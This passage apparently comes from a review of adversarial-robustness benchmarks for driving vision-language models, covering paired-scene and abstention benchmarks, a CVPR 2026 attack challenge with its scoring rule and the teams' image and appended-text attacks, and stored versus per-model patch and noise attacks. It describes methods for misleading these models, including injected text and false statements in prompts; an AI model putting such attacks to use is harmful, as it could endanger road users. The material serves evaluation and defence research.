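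### Paired scenes and reworded questions

Removing the image is a drastic change, and models may treat a black picture as a special case. A subtler test changes one relevant fact in the scene and checks whether the answer changes too. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) does this with the weather. It also asks questions with and without the image, rewords them and negates them. The benchmark has 520 images and 26,788 yes/no questions, and a program derived the correct answers from existing annotations. The paper tests six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

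For the weather test, Gangisetty and colleagues made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear scenes. The models changed their answers in an average of 29.2 percent of the pairs, ranging from 13.4 percent for Moondream to 39.3 percent for PaliGemma. Gangisetty and colleagues conclude that the models are often insensitive to changes that matter for safety. Moondream's low figure suggests this, particularly as the model answered only 36.6 percent of the questions about clear scenes correctly.

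The other figures are less informative because not every answer should change. Fog can change whether a driver should turn on the headlights, but not whether there is a traffic light. Without knowing how often the *correct* answer changes between the paired images, we can't tell whether 39 percent is too low or too high. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, but its accuracy on the weather questions was 66.7 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for LLaVA-OneVision. A fairer measure would count the pairs in which both answers are right.

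All six models did better on night scenes than on scenes in clear daylight. Many of the questions ask whether the driver should take a precaution, such as turning on the headlights, and at night the answer is usually yes. A model that tends to recommend caution gets those questions right without using the image. When Gangisetty and colleagues removed the image, models often still gave confident driving advice, though they sometimes refused to answer.

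The questions about junctions include a set based on 200 nuScenes images, which covers the positions of road users, what they will do and what the ego vehicle should do:

| Model | Correct answer is "yes" | Correct answer is "no" | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 92.3% | 14.2% | 36.2% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 51.9% | 75.1% | 69.3% | 63.5% | 49.4% |
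| SmolVLM 2.2B | 41.3% | 83.5% | 72.1% | 62.4% | 50.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 62.4% | 74.9% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 40.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 72.1% | 70.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.3% | 88.0% | 78.8% | 69.7% | 56.8% |

The first three columns together imply that about three quarters of the correct answers are "no". A program that always answered "no" would therefore score about 75 percent and beat every model here except Qwen2.5-VL, even though the benchmark is designed to expose such answering habits. Qwen2.5-VL leads on accuracy but is level with InternVL3 on balanced accuracy.

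Negation reverses the correct answer, as when a question asks whether a pedestrian is *not* present. Accuracy on the negated junction questions ranged from 40.6 to 56.8 percent. If a model has accuracy $A$ on the plain questions and overlooks the "not" in a share $n$ of the negated ones, its accuracy on the negated questions should be

$$A_{\text{neg}} = (1-n)A + n(1-A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{A - A_{\text{neg}}}{2A - 1}$$

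By this rough calculation, LLaVA-OneVision overlooked about 72 percent of the negations and Qwen2.5-VL about 38 percent. On the weather questions, Qwen2.5-VL overlooked only about 5 percent, so its trouble with junctions isn't a general inability to understand "not". These estimates are only approximate because a model's tendency to favor yes or no also affects them.

A model's answer should not change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. The models were consistent in 78.5 to 87.1 percent of cases on the weather questions, but in only 55.3 to 61.1 percent on the nuScenes junction questions. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) found that even shuffling the answer options made open and commercial models answer driving questions inconsistently. An attack that adds text to a question must therefore change more answers than harmless rewording does. If a paraphrase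 alone changes 40 percent of the answers, an attack that changes 45 percent has very little additional effect.

### Knowing when to abstain

When an attack or a dirty lens has hidden the traffic light, a model should say that the image doesn't show it. Most benchmarks have no way to reward this answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) presents DriveAnswer, a benchmark built from nuScenes that asks each of its 20,151 questions twice. The first time, the model gets enough camera images to answer. The second time, some of the necessary evidence is missing and the model should abstain. The facts of the scene and the wording of the question stay the same.

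To tell whether a car is moving, for instance, a model needs images from several moments. The weakened version has only one, in which the car may still be clearly visible. Across six of the seven question types, all the relevant objects remained visible in 60 percent of the weakened versions, so a model can't succeed just by checking whether the objects are there. A human reviewer checked 120 questions and agreed with 117 of the labels for the full evidence and 117 of those for the weakened evidence.

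Nguyen and colleagues' main test used 2,830 questions of these six types:

| Model | Correct with full evidence | Abstained with weakened evidence | Did both for the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 39.5% | 29.3% | 8.6% |

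The last column is the most useful, because a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. If Qwen3-VL's successes in the first two columns were independent, it would answer the full version correctly and abstain on the weakened one for about 27 percent of the questions. It did so for only 17.4 percent, because whether it abstained depended mostly on the type of question. On motion questions, it answered 83 percent correctly with several images but abstained less than 2 percent of the time with only one. On spatial questions, it abstained on 92 percent of the weakened versions but answered only 31 percent of the full ones correctly.

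The seventh type asks whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop. Four of the five models never abstained on the weakened version of these questions, which lacked the images needed to see how the situation was developing. "Slow" is the correct answer to 124 of the 161 test questions, so always choosing it gives 77.0 percent accuracy but 33.3 percent balanced accuracy.

In a text-only test, Nguyen and colleagues gave Gemma the question, the answer options and the labels for camera and time. Gemma answered 3.3 percent of the full-evidence questions correctly and abstained on 2,884 of 2,991. They conclude that an untrained model can't easily solve the benchmark from the text. That holds for the test as they ran it, but Gemma rarely guessed, so the result doesn't show how well a model could guess the answers from the wording. A version without the option to abstain would measure that.

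After training on matched questions, the share of questions on which the model did both things right rose sharply, to 81 percent for Gemma and 83 percent for Qwen3-VL. The models may have learned to judge evidence, or they may have learned that a single image usually means "abstain". The second explanation is more likely, because trained Gemma correctly handled every question that needs a second camera view, even though it could locate all the necessary objects in at most 21 percent of them. The text-only test can't rule out this shortcut because it used Gemma before this training.

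The test questions come from only 38 scenes, so Nguyen and colleagues resampled whole scenes to estimate uncertainty. For a trained version of Gemma with a success rate of 82.1 percent, they give an interval of 78.1 to 85.7 percent. Treating all 2,830 questions as independent would have given a margin of about 1.4 points on each side instead of nearly 4. The questions are therefore about as informative as 400 independent ones. Differences as large as those between Gemma and the other untrained models are convincing, but a difference of two or three points usually isn't.

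An adversarial benchmark could let models abstain without adopting the rest of DriveAnswer, and report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. An attack that makes a model abstain may cause the car to stop for no reason and block traffic or be hit from behind, but the car's other systems can respond to the abstention. They have no such signal when the model confidently but wrongly reports a green light.

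### The controls an adversarial benchmark needs

Each of these conditions rules out a different innocent explanation for the scores:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Clean images, run twice | The answers changed because of randomness in the model. |
| Questions without images, with a guess required | The score stayed high because the model answered from the wording. |
| The most common answer given every time | The score stayed high because one answer is usually correct. |
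| An unoptimised change of the same size | Any damage of that size would have lowered the score. |
| Harmless rewording and shuffled options | The model changes its answers whatever anybody alters. |
| A matching scene with a different correct answer | The model seems robust because it always says "stop". |
| People answering from the altered image | The alteration removed the evidence or changed the correct answer. |
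| An option to abstain | The model recognised that the image was unusable, and the benchmark counted this as an error. |

The unoptimised change has to match the attack. A perturbation attack needs random noise with the same perturbation budget, a patch attack needs an ordinary sticker in place of the patch, and a misleading sign needs a blank sign in its place. Fog and blur are poor substitutes for random noise because they usually change the image far more than the budget allows.

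Most of these controls take little compute. Finding the most common answer requires no model, and a text-only run needs each question only once, however many altered versions of the image there are. For CADA, that would add 4,702 questions per model to the 23,510 that a full test with clean and altered images already requires. Human checks take much more work, but a random sample at each severity level would be enough to estimate how many items are invalid.

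## The CVPR 2026 challenge: testing on a hidden model

CADA uses the same altered images for every model tested. In the challenge at CVPR 2026, a large annual conference on computer vision, the organisers instead chose the models, and teams competed to make new adversarial items for them. The challenge was part of a workshop on the safety of vision-language agents, which was concerned with threats such as injected instructions as well as altered pixels, according to AdvML@CV's *The 6th Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* (2026). Entrants could therefore alter images and append text to the questions.

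The organisers, Zhang and colleagues, supplied 200 driving scenes in each of two phases. Every scene had six camera images and a list of questions with reference answers. One team counted about 1,600 questions in a set, or eight per scene. Because entrants had the reference answers, they knew exactly which answers to prevent. Someone attacking a real car would not have them, but could often guess the right answer by looking at the road.

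In Phase I, from March 27 to April 20, the organisers scored entries on DriveLM-Agent. Two of the leading teams describe this model as LLaMA-Adapter trained on DriveLM, so it is apparently not the BLIP-2 system by Sima and colleagues that is also called DriveLM-Agent. Several teams ran a copy locally and used its internals to develop their attacks.

Phase II, from April 27 to May 16, used new scenes and a second model, Dolphins. The score was the average of the results on DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. Entrants knew there was a hidden model, but the organisers didn't tell them which one. Ma and colleagues trained Dolphins on a separate collection of roughly 7,000 driving videos, so an attack that exploits a quirk of DriveLM-Agent may not work on it.

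### What the score rewards

For each question, an entry received

$$\text{score} = (100 - G) \times S \times 0.99^{\,n}$$

Here $G$ is the judge model's score for the answer, from 0 to 100, $S$ is the average similarity between the six altered images and the originals, from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of characters added to the question. The organisers averaged the scores within each scene and then across scenes, so every scene counts equally however many questions it has.

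Suppose the judge gives an answer 40 points, the similarity is 0.92, and the entrant has added five characters. The score is then

$$(100 - 40) \times 0.92 \times 0.99^5 \approx 52.5$$

The first factor rewards answers that the judge rates as far from the reference. The similarity factor rewards small changes to the images, and the last factor rewards adding little or no text. Each added character lowers the score by about 1 percent, so ten characters lower it by nearly 10 percent and 69 characters halve it.

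The challenge has no perturbation budget in the usual sense. Entrants may change an image as much as they like, but lower similarity reduces their score. The penalty is fairly small. Reducing similarity from 1 to 0.92 still raises the score if the first factor rises from 40 to at least 43.5. This explains why plainly visible changes did well in a contest that rewards preserving the image.

Similarity is also a poor guide to whether an item is still valid. The organisers calculated it from a neural network's representations of the images. MR-CAS, the team that won Phase II, tried an attack that did nothing but blur the parts of the images that the questions were about. In the team's own tests, similarity stayed at 0.998, so the formula would have deducted only 0.2 percent even though the blurring damaged the evidence a person needs to answer the questions.

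### An entry that changes nothing

A team called team_hymeng submitted the Phase II images and questions unmodified and scored 36.71. Without changes, the similarity is 1 and there is no added text, so the formula reduces to $100 - G$. The judge must therefore have given the two models an average of 63.29 points for their answers to the clean items. The models lost the other 36.71 points without any attack, but those points still count toward the attacker's score.

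The size of this baseline is unsurprising. In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT grade DriveLM's answers to questions about clean images, and the average score was 66.60. A similar result on the challenge's questions would put DriveLM-Agent's baseline at 33.4, and Dolphins' would have to be 40.0 for the two to average 36.71. These are rough estimates, because the questions and the judge's instructions may have differed, and the organisers don't report a baseline for either model.

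Scores can fall below 36.71, however. An attack that lowers similarity to 0.92 without changing any answers scores 33.8, which is worse than doing nothing.

Subtracting the baseline gives a useful lower limit on the damage. Let $F$ be an entry's score, $E_0$ the average of $100 - G$ on clean items and $E_1$ the same average under attack. Similarity and the text penalty can only reduce a score, so $F$ can't exceed $E_1$, and

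$$E_1 - E_0 \;\ge\; F - 36.71$$

If an entry scores 20 points above the baseline, the judge's average score must have fallen by at least 20 points. It fell by more than 20 if the entry lost points for altering the images or adding text.

### The two leaderboards

The organisers count 54 teams, of which 21 went on to Phase II. MR-CAS's report lists 85 participating teams. Neither source explains the difference, but the larger number may include teams that registered and never made a valid submission.

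The leaderboard ranks attacks, not driving models. Every team faced the same models, and the organisers published only combined scores for Phase II. These are the five teams with the best valid results and three from lower down:

| Team | Phase I place and score | Phase II final place and score | Points above 36.71 | Smallest possible loss of clean judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 5th, 52.02 | 1st, 76.63 | 39.92 | 63% |
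| team_tong | 18th, 40.87 | 2nd, 75.93 | 39.22 | 62% |
| WZBC_AbeLiuXL | 4th, 53.92 | 3rd, 71.19 | 34.48 | 54% |
| JNU_AdvML | 3rd, 56.13 | 4th, 69.26 | 32.55 | 51% |
| team_hymeng | 1st, 56.81 | 5th, 60.63 | 23.92 | 38% |
| TIME | 13th, 43.47 | 11th, 47.77 | 11.06 | 17% |
| I am faker | 15th, 42.87 | 13th, 38.67 | 1.96 | 3% |
| team_tianyuan | outside the top 20 | 18th, 36.63 | −0.08 | none |

The Phase I winner, team_hymeng, placed sixth on the original leaderboard. It moved up to fifth after the organisers removed two teams, including the one in third place, for failing to submit a technical report.

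Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the ranking, but it changes how far apart the entries look. MR-CAS's raw score is about a quarter higher than team_hymeng's and twice that of the thirteenth-place entry. Measured in points above the baseline, its score is two thirds higher than team_hymeng's and about twenty times that of the thirteenth-place entry. Six of the twenty best Phase II entries are within two points of the untouched submission. An attack that scores 38 out of 100 may therefore have had no net effect, rather than misleading the models on more than a third of the questions.

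Small score gaps near the top don't mean much either. Only 0.70 points separate the first two teams, and the organisers warn that the same submission could score slightly differently on another run. Teams could submit twice a day, or about 40 times in Phase II. If an unchanged entry's scores varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 40 tries would be about 1.1 points above its average.

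### Why the phases are not comparable

The best score rose from 56.81 in Phase I to 76.63 in Phase II, even though Phase II was supposed to be harder. This doesn't mean that attacks work better on a hidden model, because the scenes were new, the teams had improved their methods, and the Phase II score includes the errors that Dolphins makes on clean images. If the rough estimates of 33.4 and 40.0 are correct, an attack that adds 20 points on each model would score 53.4 in Phase I and 56.7 in Phase II. Nobody has published the Phase I baseline needed to correct for this.

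The teams' reports suggest that the difference matters. The first version of team_tong's Phase II attack was close to its Phase I attack and used less computation, yet it scored 45.90, up from 40.87. WZBC_AbeLiuXL lists its official score after adding each component. The third score, 53.92, matches the team's Phase I result, so the next, 62.26, is probably from Phase II. The team credits the whole increase of 8.34 points, the largest on the list, to a new component, but part of it may come from the change of scenes and models.

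Rankings are safer to compare than scores, though they have the same problem to a lesser degree. Seventeen teams appear in the top 20 of both phases, and the Spearman correlation between their two rankings is 0.51, or 0.73 without team_tong. The organisers conclude that doing well against a known model doesn't guarantee doing well against a hidden one. That is probably true, but team_tong's rise is weak evidence for it, because the team largely rebuilt its attack between the phases and gained 30 points during Phase II alone. A proper test would score the same attack on both models.

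### How much the hidden model adds

A hidden model is meant to prevent entrants from tailoring an attack to one system, and one team's results suggest that this risk is real. Before submitting, team_tong estimated its scores locally with the known model. The newer version of its attack scored 84.23 locally and 62.37 officially, while an older version scored 65.72 locally and 71.25 officially. The team concluded that the newer version was too specialised to the known model. The team may be right, but the local estimates came from small samples of scenes, and the official score doesn't show which of the two models caused the shortfall.

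Averaging the two models' scores weakens the test. Suppose an attack raises DriveLM-Agent's score to 95 and has no effect on Dolphins, which stays at its estimated baseline of 40. The combined score is 67.5, enough for fifth place in a phase meant to reward transfer. The top entries scored higher. Even if MR-CAS had a perfect 100 on DriveLM-Agent, its score on Dolphins must have been at least 53.3, well above the estimated baseline. The same calculation gives 38.5 for JNU_AdvML in fourth place, so its attack may well have transferred, but its published score is also compatible with no transfer.

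The hidden model wasn't completely hidden, either. A team that could estimate its score on DriveLM-Agent could work out the other half:

$$F_{\text{hidden}} = 2F - F_{\text{known}}$$

Entrants could get two official scores a day, which let them see which changes helped on the hidden model and adapt to it without knowing its name. Several leading teams used these scores to choose between versions. Readers of the organisers' earlier papers might also have guessed the name, because those papers describe attacks on DriveLM and Dolphins together.

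Results on a single hidden model also reveal little about how an attack would affect others. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, noise developed on DriveLM lowered the score of LLaVA, a general model, by 17.9 points, GPT-4V's by 14.8 and Dolphins' by only about three. Dolphins answered different questions from the other two, so part of this difference may come from the test material. Even so, how well an attack appears to transfer could depend heavily on which model the organisers pick.

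### What subtracting the baseline cannot fix

The baseline comes from one submission. A small error in it would shift every entry's margin by the same amount. That would hardly matter for the leaders, but it could change whether the six entries near the bottom beat the baseline at all.

Subtracting the baseline also doesn't separate the damage to the answers from how much the attack changed the images. An entry with a score of 56.7 may have reached an average error of 56.7 while leaving the images almost untouched, or an average error of 70.9 while reducing similarity to 0.80. The second attack does much more harm and is easier to notice, yet both score 20 points above the baseline. Likewise, an entry at the baseline could be a weak attack or a moderately harmful one that changed the images too much.

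Removing the models' existing errors still leaves the answers they got right by luck. Xie and colleagues found that, without visual features, DriveLM-Agent was over 90 percent accurate on DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about how objects move. If the challenge included questions like these, the attacks would look weaker than they are. A text-only run on the same 200 scenes would show how large this effect was.

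The judge is another source of uncertainty. Xie and colleagues found that GPT's scores for the same answers depend on the prompt. The scores were nearly uniform when the prompt contained only the answer and the reference, and varied more when it also included the question, a detailed marking scheme and facts about the scene. A different prompt could therefore raise or lower the baseline and widen or narrow the gaps between entries. Subtracting 36.71 corrects for these effects only if the judge treats clean and attacked answers alike.

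The challenge also had no unoptimised control, and MR-CAS's local tests suggest that one would have been informative. Its attack combined blur with meaningless characters in the images. These are the judge's scores, where 100 would mean that a substitute model gave the same answers as before:

| Change to the images | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Blur only | 74.5 |
| Blur and ordinary words | 64.4 |
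| Blur and random characters | 58.3 |
| Blur and optimised characters | 54.4 |

Adding optimised characters to the blur lowered the score by 20 points, but adding random characters lowered it by 16. Most of the effect therefore came from cluttering the image, which is closer to a corruption than to a carefully chosen attack. As in the typographic study by Chung and colleagues, the numbers measure whether answers changed, not whether they were wrong.

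### What the leading entries had in common

The organisers studied the reports of the five highest-ranked valid teams. The methods differ a good deal, but all five teams worked mainly on the images. Four added no text to the questions. The fifth, team_tong, added a few characters to most types of question and lost less than 4 percent of its score on average for doing so. When team_hymeng tried adding text instead of altering images, it scored 37.84, only about a point above the untouched submission. This result reflects the scoring rule as well as the models, because the length penalty would have cancelled most of the benefit of a longer, more persuasive addition.

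The leaders also attacked the scene as a whole, because damaging one view may leave the evidence intact in another. Team_hymeng scored 18 points lower when it put less text in the side-camera images, and team_tong lost 15 to 18 points in local tests when it altered only the regions around individual objects. The organisers conclude that six cameras alone don't make a model robust. That holds for an attacker who can edit all six images, but a single misleading sign by the road would appear in only one or two of them.

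To make their attacks work on the hidden model, the teams avoided relying on the known model's exact answers. JNU_AdvML tried to disturb the internal features that carry visual information to the language model, assuming that different models represent scenes in partly similar ways. Others varied the images while developing the attack so that it would still work after small changes in processing. MR-CAS and team_hymeng used visible text, which requires no access to a model's internals, but they disagree about why it works. In MR-CAS's tests, random characters did more damage than ordinary words, whereas team_hymeng got its best results from phrases related to the scene and its dangers. Both effects could be real, since visual clutter and the meaning of the text can each interfere with a model's answers.

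Several teams used different approaches for different types of question, and WZBC_AbeLiuXL explains why. Open questions, such as which objects matter, were relatively easy to disrupt. Questions about signs and barriers, collisions and safe actions were harder to disrupt because the model often gave short, confident answers. The average score may therefore exaggerate the danger if incomplete lists of objects account for much of the score. But a short answer that stays the same under attack can also be one the model gives by default, regardless of the image.

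These common features may have helped the teams succeed, but this is unproven. All five reports come from teams that did well, and the less successful teams may have done many of the same things.

### Lessons for later competitions

Entrants had to submit their images as JPEG files. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which can remove part of a faint perturbation. This mattered more because 1,200 images had to fit into 50 megabytes, or about 42 kilobytes each. Several teams found that an attack could look strong during development but weaken once they saved the files. The organisers recommend treating compression and resizing as part of the test. A benchmark that omits them may overestimate attacks that depend on exact pixel values. However, the processing should resemble what the car's own software does to its camera images.

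They also recommend keeping the final scenes, image processing and models hidden. In Phase II, entrants had the scenes and questions in advance, and only the second model was secret. Hiding the wording of the questions could matter just as much. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a standard attack lowered DriveLM's score by 14.06 points with the original wording but by an average of only 1.67 points across five equivalent wordings. Their own attack, designed to survive rewording, lowered the score by 16.97 points with the original wording and by an average of 6.62 points across the equivalent ones. An attack developed for one fixed list of questions may therefore be much less effective when a passenger or another program phrases the request differently.

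For future contests, the organisers propose giving entrants separate figures for changes in the answers, image similarity, the penalty for added text and transfer between models. They also want results for each category of question, so that a gain on easy questions isn't mistaken for a general one. Publishing each model's clean score alongside these figures would require only one extra submission per phase. Readers could then see whether an attack that scored 67 had misled both models or only the one its makers had on their own computers.

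## Comparing models under attack

A driving VLM's score under attack depends partly on which model the attack was designed for. Benchmark makers can give every model the same stored set of adversarial items, as Wang and colleagues did with CADA, or create a separate set by attacking each model. The two designs can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### One stored set for every model

Stored items are convenient because every model is tested on the same pictures, people have to check only one set for valid answers, and other researchers can repeat the test. The test is also quick to run. At 1.34 seconds per answer, Dolphins could answer CADA's 18,808 adversarial items in about seven hours.

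A stored set of adversarial images unfairly favours models unlike the surrogate. The attacker searches for pixel changes that distort the features the surrogate extracts, and these changes mislead another model only to the extent that it relies on similar features. A search on that other model might have found changes that harm it as much as the stored ones harm the surrogate.

Wang and colleagues tried their CAD attack on Dolphins with five different surrogates. Dolphins scored 44.88 on clean items. Its score fell to 34.67 when the surrogate was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with sentences, but only to 41.45 when the surrogate was a similar model called VLMo. The loss was about three times as large with CLIP as with VLMo. Dolphins uses a version of CLIP as its vision encoder, which may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because a third surrogate,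 BLIP, lowered the score by almost exactly as much as CLIP did.

A stored set can even reverse a ranking. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, compared Dolphins with two other driving VLMs, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They developed one patch on each model, put it on a roadside advertising panel in the CARLA simulator, and showed it to all three. These are the shares of video frames at a pedestrian crossing in which the model recommended the unsafe action that the attacker wanted:

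| Patch developed on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

OmniDrive looks like the most robust model when the stored patch comes from Dolphins, but the least robust when it comes from either of the others. Each figure comes from one patch and roughly 50 frames. Even if the frames are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 13 points, so only the largest gaps in the table are convincing.

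Fernandez and colleagues summarise the table with a transfer rate, which divides a patch's success on a new model by its success on the model it came from:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\text{success of patch } i \text{ on model } j}{\text{success of patch } i \text{ on model } i}$$

The paper averages the incoming transfer rates for each model and finds Dolphins the most vulnerable to transferred patches, at 0.820, and OmniDrive the least, at 0.810. However, the rate for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive doesn't follow the paper's own formula. The paper gives 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by 84.4, but the formula requires division by 71.7, which gives 1.01. Correcting this raises OmniDrive's average to 0.89 and makes it the most vulnerable model. It also weakens the paper's argument that patches transfer best between models with similar vision encoders, since the paper classes OmniDrive's encoder as different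 from the others.

Developing the stored items on several models at once makes the comparison fairer. When the same group optimised a single patch on all three models together, the patch succeeded in 64.3 percent of frames for Dolphins, 69.8 percent for OmniDrive and 63.5 percent for LeapVAD. These rates are much closer together than those in any row of the table except the last. A model that wasn't used to develop the items would still have an advantage.

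A stored set of adversarial examples is made using the surrogate models available at the time. Newer models increasingly differ from those surrogates in their encoders, image resolution and training data, and their scores on the old set may rise for that reason alone. Once the set is public, developers may also train on it, deliberately or by accident. Rising scores on CADA between 2025 and 2030 would therefore be poor evidence that driving VLMs were becoming harder to attack.

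### A new attack on each model

Attacking each model separately removes the advantage of being unlike the surrogate, but it takes far more work. Fernandez and colleagues needed about 6,000 queries to develop one patch without access to a model's internals. If a benchmark did this for each of CADA's 4,702 clean items, running the queries on Dolphins would take over 14 months on a single graphics card. People would then have to check the new images for valid answers, and repeat this for each additional model.

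A white-box search, which uses the model's internals, is much faster. ADvLM, a white-box attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for a single perturbation that misleads the model across several wordings of the same question and across changes in viewpoint. A language model supplies the wordings. For video, the search concentrates on frames in which the model attends to different parts of the scene, so the perturbation covers more of the drive.

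Zhang and colleagues compared ADvLM with four other attacks. These are the models' final scores:

| Attack | DriveLM | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.55 | 42.63 |
| FGSM | 56.01 | 43.61 |
| AnyAttack | 54.67 | 42.28 |
| AttackVLM | 54.08 | 41.96 |
| PGD | 42.49 | 33.60 |
| ADvLM | 39.58 | 32.99 |

FGSM and PGD both use the model's internals, but FGSM changes the image in one step, while PGD refines the change over many. Both models would appear almost immune in a benchmark that used only FGSM. A good score after a fresh attack can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker's search was poor. AnyAttack and AttackVLM don't use the internals, which probably explains their weak results here.

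Access to the model mattered particularly for DriveLM's accuracy component. The score stayed at 70.00 under CAD, which had no access to DriveLM. ADvLM, which had access, lowered it from 71.43 to 52.38, which would be a drop from 30 to 22 correct answers out of 42. Altering the image can therefore change DriveLM's answers to the accuracy questions, at least when the attacker knows the model, and CAD's failure to change the score was partly a limit of the attack. The table doesn't show whether DriveLM or Dolphins is more robust, because they answered different questions.

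Even with the same attack method, results can vary a lot. In a separate study, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested the same three models in what seems to be the same simulated highway scene, with a patch of the same size on a billboard. The success rates of the two studies give opposite rankings:

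| Model | Comparative study | Transfer study, own patch |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| OmniDrive | 75.6% | 85.7% |
| LeapVAD | 81.7% | 73.9% |

LeapVAD is the most affected model in one study and the least affected in the other. The comparative study's error margins, about three points, are too small to explain this difference. The study describes its patch search as querying Dolphins in one place and all the models in another, so the patches may not have been equally specific to each model. The two searches may also have produced patches of different quality. Developing several patches per model would show how much of the difference is due to chance. All the attacks were clearly effective, since without a patch the models recommended the unsafe action in only 4 to 6 percent of frames.

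### Both designs in one benchmark

*AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests stored and fresh attacks on the same questions. It draws on eight public driving datasets, with over 10,000 scenes and 18,000 questions about single front-camera images. It compares two general models, GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-1.6, with four driving-tuned ones: Dolphins, the small EM-VLM4AD, and two versions of DriveLM that Hua and colleagues trained.

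For the stored items, they developed noise on Llama 3.2, a general vision-language model from Meta. They then attacked each open model using its own internals. Both attacks could change a pixel value by up to 16 of its 255 steps, about as much as CADA's level 3. Two further tests left the image alone and added text to the prompt. One added a false statement about the scene and the other an instruction to misread it. The table gives the plain average of each model's accuracy over five sets of closed questions:

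| Model | Clean | Stored noise | Noise for this model | False statement | Harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.4% | 62.5% | not tested | 47.6% | 63.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 63.9% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 45.8% | 60.3% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 53.6% | 53.6% | 14.6% | 36.8% | 51.5% |
| Dolphins | 52.7% | 50.8% | 2.6% | 36.8% | 49.5% |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 45.4% | 44.8% | 13.5% | 44.5% | 45.6% |
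| EM-VLM4AD | 35.0% | 34.9% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 35.5% |

LLaVA's accuracy fell by 2.5 points under the stored noise and by 63 points under noise made for it, so the stored result alone would make the model look robust. Its accuracy under the noise made for it was also far below chance, so that attack pushed the model towards wrong answers, as it was designed to, rather than only hiding the information it needed.

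When each model was attacked with noise made for it, EM-VLM4AD kept the most accuracy, probably because it made little use of the images. On one of the five question sets, its accuracy was 48.2 percent on clean images, 48.2 percent with stored noise and 48.4 percent with noise made for it. Hua and colleagues, however, describe it as the most resilient model in this test. DriveLM-Challenge's accuracy on two of the sets was identical to two decimal places on clean images, with stored noise, after false statements and after harmful instructions, so it probably gave nearly the same answers throughout. A text-only test could confirm that.

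The paper makes conflicting claims about model size. According to its summary, smaller models are more fragile under adversarial attack, but according to its safety section, larger models are weaker against white-box attacks and stronger against other attacks. The white-box results contradict the summary, since the smallest model lost the least accuracy and the two largest open models lost almost all of theirs. The claim about other attacks holds only if models are compared by their accuracy under attack. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model under stored noise, but it lost the most points.

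Nobody outside OpenAI can run the white-box attack on GPT-4o-mini, because its internals aren't public. It therefore has no result for the attack that did the most damage to the other models. The missing result isn't evidence of robustness, and averaging GPT-4o-mini's results over only the other attacks would overstate its robustness.

### General and driving-tuned models

AutoTrust's best-known finding is that general models beat driving-tuned ones on overall trustworthiness, with GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA in the top two places. The adversarial tests are only a small part of that overall rating. Hua and colleagues rate five areas: factual accuracy and confidence, safety (which covers the four tests above), robustness to unusual conditions, privacy, and fairness. Within each area, they average the test scores and compare every model with the best one.

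The models differed widely on privacy. When the prompt asked for identifying details and a personal profile of people in the scene, GPT-4o-mini refused 98.5 percent of the time and LLaVA 30.6 percent, while Dolphins and DriveLM-Agent never refused. These rates matter to a company that stores recordings of city streets, but they don't show whether altered pixels would make a model miss a red light. On fairness, Hua and colleagues found that both general-purpose and driving-tuned models struggled to treat different people and vehicles alike, and that the driving-tuned ones scored lower. Their robustness tests used rain, snow, fog, night scenes and random noise. LLaVA scored highest on these, at 65.6 percent, followed by GPT-4o-mini at 62.5 and Dolphins at 60.1.

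The general models may therefore be easy to attack, as LLaVA was, despite their higher overall ranking. The ranking also doesn't show that training on driving data makes a model less trustworthy. The four driving-tuned models started from different and mostly older language models, one with only 738 million parameters, so their age and size could explain much of the gap.

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* reaches the opposite conclusion, suggesting that specialising in driving may give a model some protection. Its attack altered driving videos and counted as successful if fewer than half of the words in a model's description stayed the same. On nuScenes, the success rate was 47.1 percent for Dolphins, which is tuned for driving, compared with 83 percent for Video-LLaVA and 96.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL.

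Measuring word overlap gives Dolphins an advantage, however. The paper notes that Dolphins has learned the vocabulary of driving scenes, and a model that keeps repeating the same phrases about cars and roads will have high word overlap even when the facts change. The experiment also had no second run on the clean videos, so nobody knows how much each model's wording varies without an attack.

A cleaner test would attack a general model and a driving-tuned version of it. The model in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* would suit this test because the Qwen Team built it on Qwen3.5-4B without changing the architecture. If the driving version's score fell more on the same questions under attacks of equal effort, the driving training would be the likely cause.

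### Do better models lose more?

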